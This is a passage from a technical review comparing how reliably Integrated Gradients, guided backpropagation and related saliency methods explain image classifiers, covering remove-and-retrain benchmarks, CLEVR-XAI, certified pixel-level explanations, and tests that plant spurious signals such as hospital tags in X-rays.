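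Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both stability and fidelity in most cases. But smoothing can also change what a map shows. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps resembled those of guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution at low β. Sixt and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and most versions of LRP discard information about the class, so the resemblance isn't necessarily an improvement.

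### Training networks for stable attributions

Another remedy is to change the network. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train it to keep its IG attributions stable. For each training image x, they look for a slightly altered copy x* that maximises a penalty, and then adjust the weights to reduce

loss(x) + λ · Σ_i |IG_i(x, x*)|

Here IG runs from the original image to the altered copy and attributes the change in the training loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

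The absolute values stop attributions of opposite sign from cancelling. Attributions of 3 and −3 add 6 to the penalty, but would add nothing without the absolute values. By completeness, the attributions would then sum to loss(x*) − loss(x). With λ = 1, the whole expression would equal the loss on the altered image, which is what ordinary adversarial training minimises.

Chen and colleagues tested ordinary training, adversarial training and a version of their method that combines the penalty with adversarial training. They attacked each network's IG maps with Ghorbani and colleagues' method and measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top group, which was 1,000 pixels for the flower photographs and 100 for the other datasets. The accuracy figures are for unaltered images, and all figures are percentages.

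| Dataset | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, adversarial training | Overlap, Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 90.9 | 85.4 |
| Traffic signs | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 98.6 | 95.7 |
| Flowers | 8.1 | 55.9 | 66.3 | 86.8 | 82.4 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the gain on the flowers, but the IG penalty adds to it on every dataset. Accuracy falls by up to 5.4 percentage points. The penalty was still large when training stopped, and Chen and colleagues report that training became very unstable in deeper networks. The method can't be used to explain an existing network, since it produces a different one. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable attribution isn't necessarily correct.

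Two papers from 2026 continue work on such methods. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal responses, and studies the stability of gradient and IG maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* looks for ways to reduce curvature without adding an explicit penalty. For attention-based maps of vision transformers, it finds that stability depends instead on the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread.

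*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* doesn't change the network. It weights the gradients along IG's path unequally to reduce the influence of irregular ones, and a temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. The paper's limit on how far the map can move has one part that doesn't depend on T and another proportional to 1/(2T), so the limit shrinks as T rises. But a very high T makes softmax weights nearly equal, as in ordinary IG, so the limit alone doesn't show that unequal weights give more stable maps than equal ones.

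### Guarantees for individual pixels

None of these remedies guarantees that a particular pixel will stay bright. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide such a guarantee for any saliency method. They add random noise to many copies of a photograph, compute a map for each, and record whether each pixel is among the top K per cent. If a pixel gets the same result with a probability above a threshold τ, they certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise, they leave it undecided. A certified result holds for every change to the image with a length below

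R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for example, R is about 0.17.

The guarantee applies to the combined result from the noisy copies, not to the original map, and it covers only small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, altering every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 is a change of Euclidean length about 12. Even with σ = 1 and τ = 0.99, the guarantee would cover lengths only up to R = 2.3.

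Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods, among them IG and guided backpropagation, on five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. They measured the share of certified pixels, whether those pixels lay on the right object, and how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the important ones. LRP and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records how the output changes, balanced the three measures best.

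## Comparisons where the right answer is known

Some tests remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the network's score falls. But the altered images are unlike the training data, so the score may fall for that reason rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Some researchers therefore retrain the network on the altered images. Others build tasks in which they know beforehand which part of the image the network needs.

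### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy suffers because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the altered images, but the first network couldn't use it.

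Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average the results.

If a method finds the important pixels, the new network should do badly. As controls, Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and the Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, where lower is better for the method:

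| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| IG | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| IG, squared and averaged | 70.8 | 58.3 | 29.4 |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged | 69.7 | 52.2 | 15.5 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation are no better than random guessing. They report the same pattern on Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). The one exception in their figures is that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed.

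The last two rows of the table use SmoothGrad-Squared, which computes maps for 15 noisy copies of the image, squares their values and averages them. It did far better than random, unlike ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring.

The poor result is partly due to the signs of the values. The basic rankings run from the most positive value to the most negative, so the pixels left after removing 90 per cent are the most negative ones, which may also lie on the object. A second experiment, in which Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, supports this reading. New networks reached 70.4 per cent accuracy with IG and 71.0 per cent with guided backpropagation, compared with 63.6 per cent for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were more useful to a new network than random pixels. Squaring the values, which ranks pixels by magnitude regardless of sign, made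 all three basic methods slightly better than random.

The settings for IG were also unfavourable. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline and 25 steps, and Swain and Singhi's measurements suggest that so few steps can leave large errors.

Other researchers got similar results on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy didn't drop for IG or guided backpropagation until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did poorly, and points out that it did so despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

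### What retraining measures

Retraining replaces the network under study with a new one, which may use different features. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. All 16 shared a source of noise. They removed features in the worst order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone. They took this as evidence that ROAR works.

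But a model can rely on a feature that says nothing about the label by itself. Suppose z determines the label, η is noise, and there are three features:

x₁ = z + η
x₂ = 2z + η
x₃ = η

A model that computes x₁ − x₃ recovers z exactly, using x₃ to cancel the noise. Setting x₃ to zero ruins its predictions. A retrained model can compute x₂ − x₁ instead and do just as well without x₃. ROAR would therefore penalise a map for marking x₃, although the original model depended on it. The benchmark measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which may not reflect which features the original network used.

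Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They remove different shares of the pixels partly to detect this.

Another problem is that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the benchmark paints over it. The new network can then get the answer from the position of the painted patch, and the good map gets a bad score.

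Rong and colleagues tested how much class information masks leak by training networks on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels would be removed. The masks came from IG, guided backpropagation and variants of both. With masks from one version of IG, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for complete images. Such leakage might also explain an odd result in Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap figures. For guided backpropagation, accuracy rose from 55.5 to 59.8 per cent as the share of removed pixels went from 50 to 90 per cent, even though less of each photograph remained.

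Rong and colleagues' remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to recognise. It fills each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12 + noise

If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. When pixels were filled in this way, the rankings of methods hardly depended on whether the networks were retrained, so ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

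ROAD also made the results more consistent. A good method should do well both when the most important pixels are removed first and when the least important are. The method rankings from the two orders had a correlation of about zero when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and about 0.6 with ROAD's filling. In this test, plain IG was among the better methods, while plain guided backpropagation did badly in both orders. Squaring guided backpropagation's maps for noisy copies of the image and averaging them again improved its results.

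ROAD doesn't remove a bias towards maps with large, connected patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) demonstrated this bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using photographs of birds. Networks retrained on photographs with half the pixels removed, scattered at random, were 71 per cent accurate. When the removed half was one random rectangle, accuracy was only 28 per cent. Neither choice of pixels depended on a network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

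Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from IG and several other methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The bias puts fine-grained maps, such as those from IG and guided backpropagation, at a disadvantage. It may also explain some of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that that method tended to remove whole objects while the basic methods removed scattered pixels.

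ROAR shows that a fall in the model's score when pixels are removed without retraining is poor evidence for either IG or guided backpropagation, because removing random pixels can also cause a large fall. It doesn't establish that the two methods are as uninformative as random maps.

### Finding the right object

A more direct test is whether the bright pixels lie on the object the network should use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the pointing game, which measures how often a map's highest pixel falls on the right object. IG scored 0.635, the plain gradient 0.556 and SmoothGrad 0.789, and their confidence intervals overlap barely or not at all.

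In photographs, however, a network may recognise an object by its background, and then a correct map would highlight the background instead of the object. Arras and colleagues also note that always pointing to the centre of a photograph does well in the pointing game. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, avoids both problems with computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 geometric objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The question determines which object matters, and the background holds no useful information.

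The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve comparing or counting objects. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues compared maps for correct answers with the exact outline of the relevant object, using two measures:

mass accuracy = sum of the map's values on the object / sum over the whole image
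rank accuracy = share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie on the object

where K is the number of pixels in the object. Both measures use maps without negative values. Suppose a map of five pixels has the values 6, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the object covers the first two. The mass accuracy is 7/10 = 0.7. The two highest values are 6 and 2, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

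| Questions, target and measure | IG | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, relevant object, mass | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Simple, relevant object, rank | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Simple, any object, mass | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Simple, any object, rank | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Complex, objects singled out by the question, mass | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
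| Complex, objects singled out by the question, rank | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

IG and guided backpropagation both did clearly better than the plain gradient. IG put a larger share of its attribution on the relevant object than guided backpropagation did for simple questions, but the two methods ranked pixels equally well. LRP was the best of the methods at finding the relevant object.

IG's scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, its mass and rank accuracy on simple questions were both only 0.27. The scores in the table use the average colour of the training images as the baseline. This is grey like the background, so the input minus the baseline is small over most of the background, whatever the network does. This probably explains much of the 0.97 for marking any object. It explains less of the 0.71 for marking the relevant object, because the other objects also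 differ from the baseline.

Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose each method's best settings, including how to combine the three colour channels. This favours methods with many settings. They also increased the number of IG steps from 300, to as many as 30,000, until the attributions added up to within 1 per cent of the correct total. An ordinary user would rarely compute IG so carefully or know which baseline works best.

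They considered whether the outline of the object is the right answer. A network could identify a shape partly from its shadow, which lies outside the outline, but it can find a colour only on the object. The scores for colour questions were similar, with a mass accuracy of 0.70 for IG and 0.64 for guided backpropagation. This supports using the outlines for the other questions too.

### Why guided backpropagation can find the object and still fail randomisation

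Arras and colleagues present their results as contradicting the weight-randomisation test, which guided backpropagation failed. They suspect that randomising a network moves the test too far from the prediction that a map should explain. But the two results are compatible, because a map can depend on the question without depending on the class score.

In the CLEVR network, the convolutional layers process the scene without the question. The dense layers then combine pairs of positions in the scene with the question, so a different question activates different ReLUs there. Guided backpropagation depends on which ReLUs were active, so its map can move from a sphere to a cube when the question changes.

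In an ordinary image classifier, choosing a different class changes only the starting signal of the backward pass, which hardly affects a guided backpropagation map. The equivalent test on CLEVR would keep the question fixed and compare the maps for two answers, such as "red" and "blue". Arras and colleagues computed maps only for the answer the network gave, so guided backpropagation could mark the same sphere for both answers without lowering its score on their benchmark.

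The plain background also helps, because guided backpropagation sends little signal back to areas of uniform color. None of this depends on the map looking different when the weights are random. A map can therefore locate what a trained network responded to but be useless for checking whether the network was trained.

### Planting a fault in the network

Another way to know the right answer is to train a network to rely on something it shouldn't. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The network classified 97 per cent of the backgrounds alone correctly, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on them.

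Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for 190 images with an ideal map that marks only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. IG scored 0.70, the plain gradient 0.62 and guided backpropagation 0.58. Against a second ideal map, weighted by the method's own attributions for the background without the animal, IG scored 0.85, the gradient 0.83 and guided backpropagation 0.82. They conclude that the methods can reveal a reliance on the background.

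The scores depend on which ideal map is used. SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.06 against the first ideal map but 0.89 against the second. A few very bright pixels can make a map look unlike a uniformly bright background even if those pixels all lie on the background. The difference between IG and guided backpropagation on the first measure is therefore limited evidence that IG is better at finding this fault.

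The same study tested a different fault by giving 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label. The researchers compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so a user would struggle to find labelling errors by looking at the maps. The methods may not be at fault, because a network may use the same parts of an animal to support either label.

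### What users concluded from the maps

The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. Guided backpropagation wasn't included. These are the median ratings:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
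|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants shown IG maps gave the same median rating to the normal network and the one that relied on the background. IG had scored well against the ideal map, so a map can contain evidence of a fault without leading people to reject the network. Participants did reject the network trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they saw that its predictions were wrong.

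### When nobody knows what to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew what the fault was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. Their spurious signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network could estimate the age group from it.

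To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called the network faulty if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images into the class linked to the signal, and normal if no signal moved more than 10 per cent. They then compared maps in three ways:

- For an image with the tag, does the faulty network's map mark the tag? This tests whether a user who suspects the tag can confirm it.
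- For an image without the tag, do the maps of the faulty and normal networks look different? If they don't, a user who has never seen the tag gets no warning.
- For an image with the tag, does the normal network's map resemble the faulty one's? If it does, the method can raise a false alarm.

The attribution methods, including IG and guided backpropagation, could reveal a visible signal such as the tag if the user already suspected it. They were less effective for the blurred background, and they could also mark a signal that the network ignored. When the signal was unknown, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

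The last result is partly unavoidable, because a saliency map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. Someone testing a hospital's network on X-rays without tags could examine many correct maps and never learn that a tag would change the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend computing attributions for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that the signal predicts.

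They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method tested. The other two methods were training-point ranking, which shows the most influential training images, and concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Participants who hadn't been told about possible spurious signals couldn't detect the faulty networks with any of the methods. Concept activation was the only method that helped those who had been told, and only when the signal was visible.

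Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Zhou and colleagues also planted signals in images and found attribution methods ineffective for signals that people can't easily see. Nguyen and colleagues found that attribution maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious correlations and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a network with a planted correlation to check a new way of choosing between methods. It found that a smoothed and squared version of IG did better than plain IG, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' results.

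The table below collects the main results for both methods.

| Study | Task | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | ImageNet accuracy after removing 90% of pixels and retraining (lower is better; random 63.5%) | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* | Removing pixels and retraining on CIFAR-10 | No drop in accuracy until 70% removed | No drop in accuracy until 70% removed |
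| Rong and colleagues | Removing pixels on CIFAR-10 with less visible filling, no retraining | Among the better methods | Poor in both removal orders |
| Arras and colleagues | Finding the relevant object, simple questions | Mass 0.71, rank 0.53 (0.27 for both with a black baseline) | Mass 0.58, rank 0.53 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Similarity to a map of the planted background | 0.70 | 0.58 |
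| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Users' median rating of a normal and a faulty network | 3 for both | Not tested |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Detecting a planted signal in X-rays and dog photographs | Not reliable if the signal is unknown | Not reliable if the signal is unknown |
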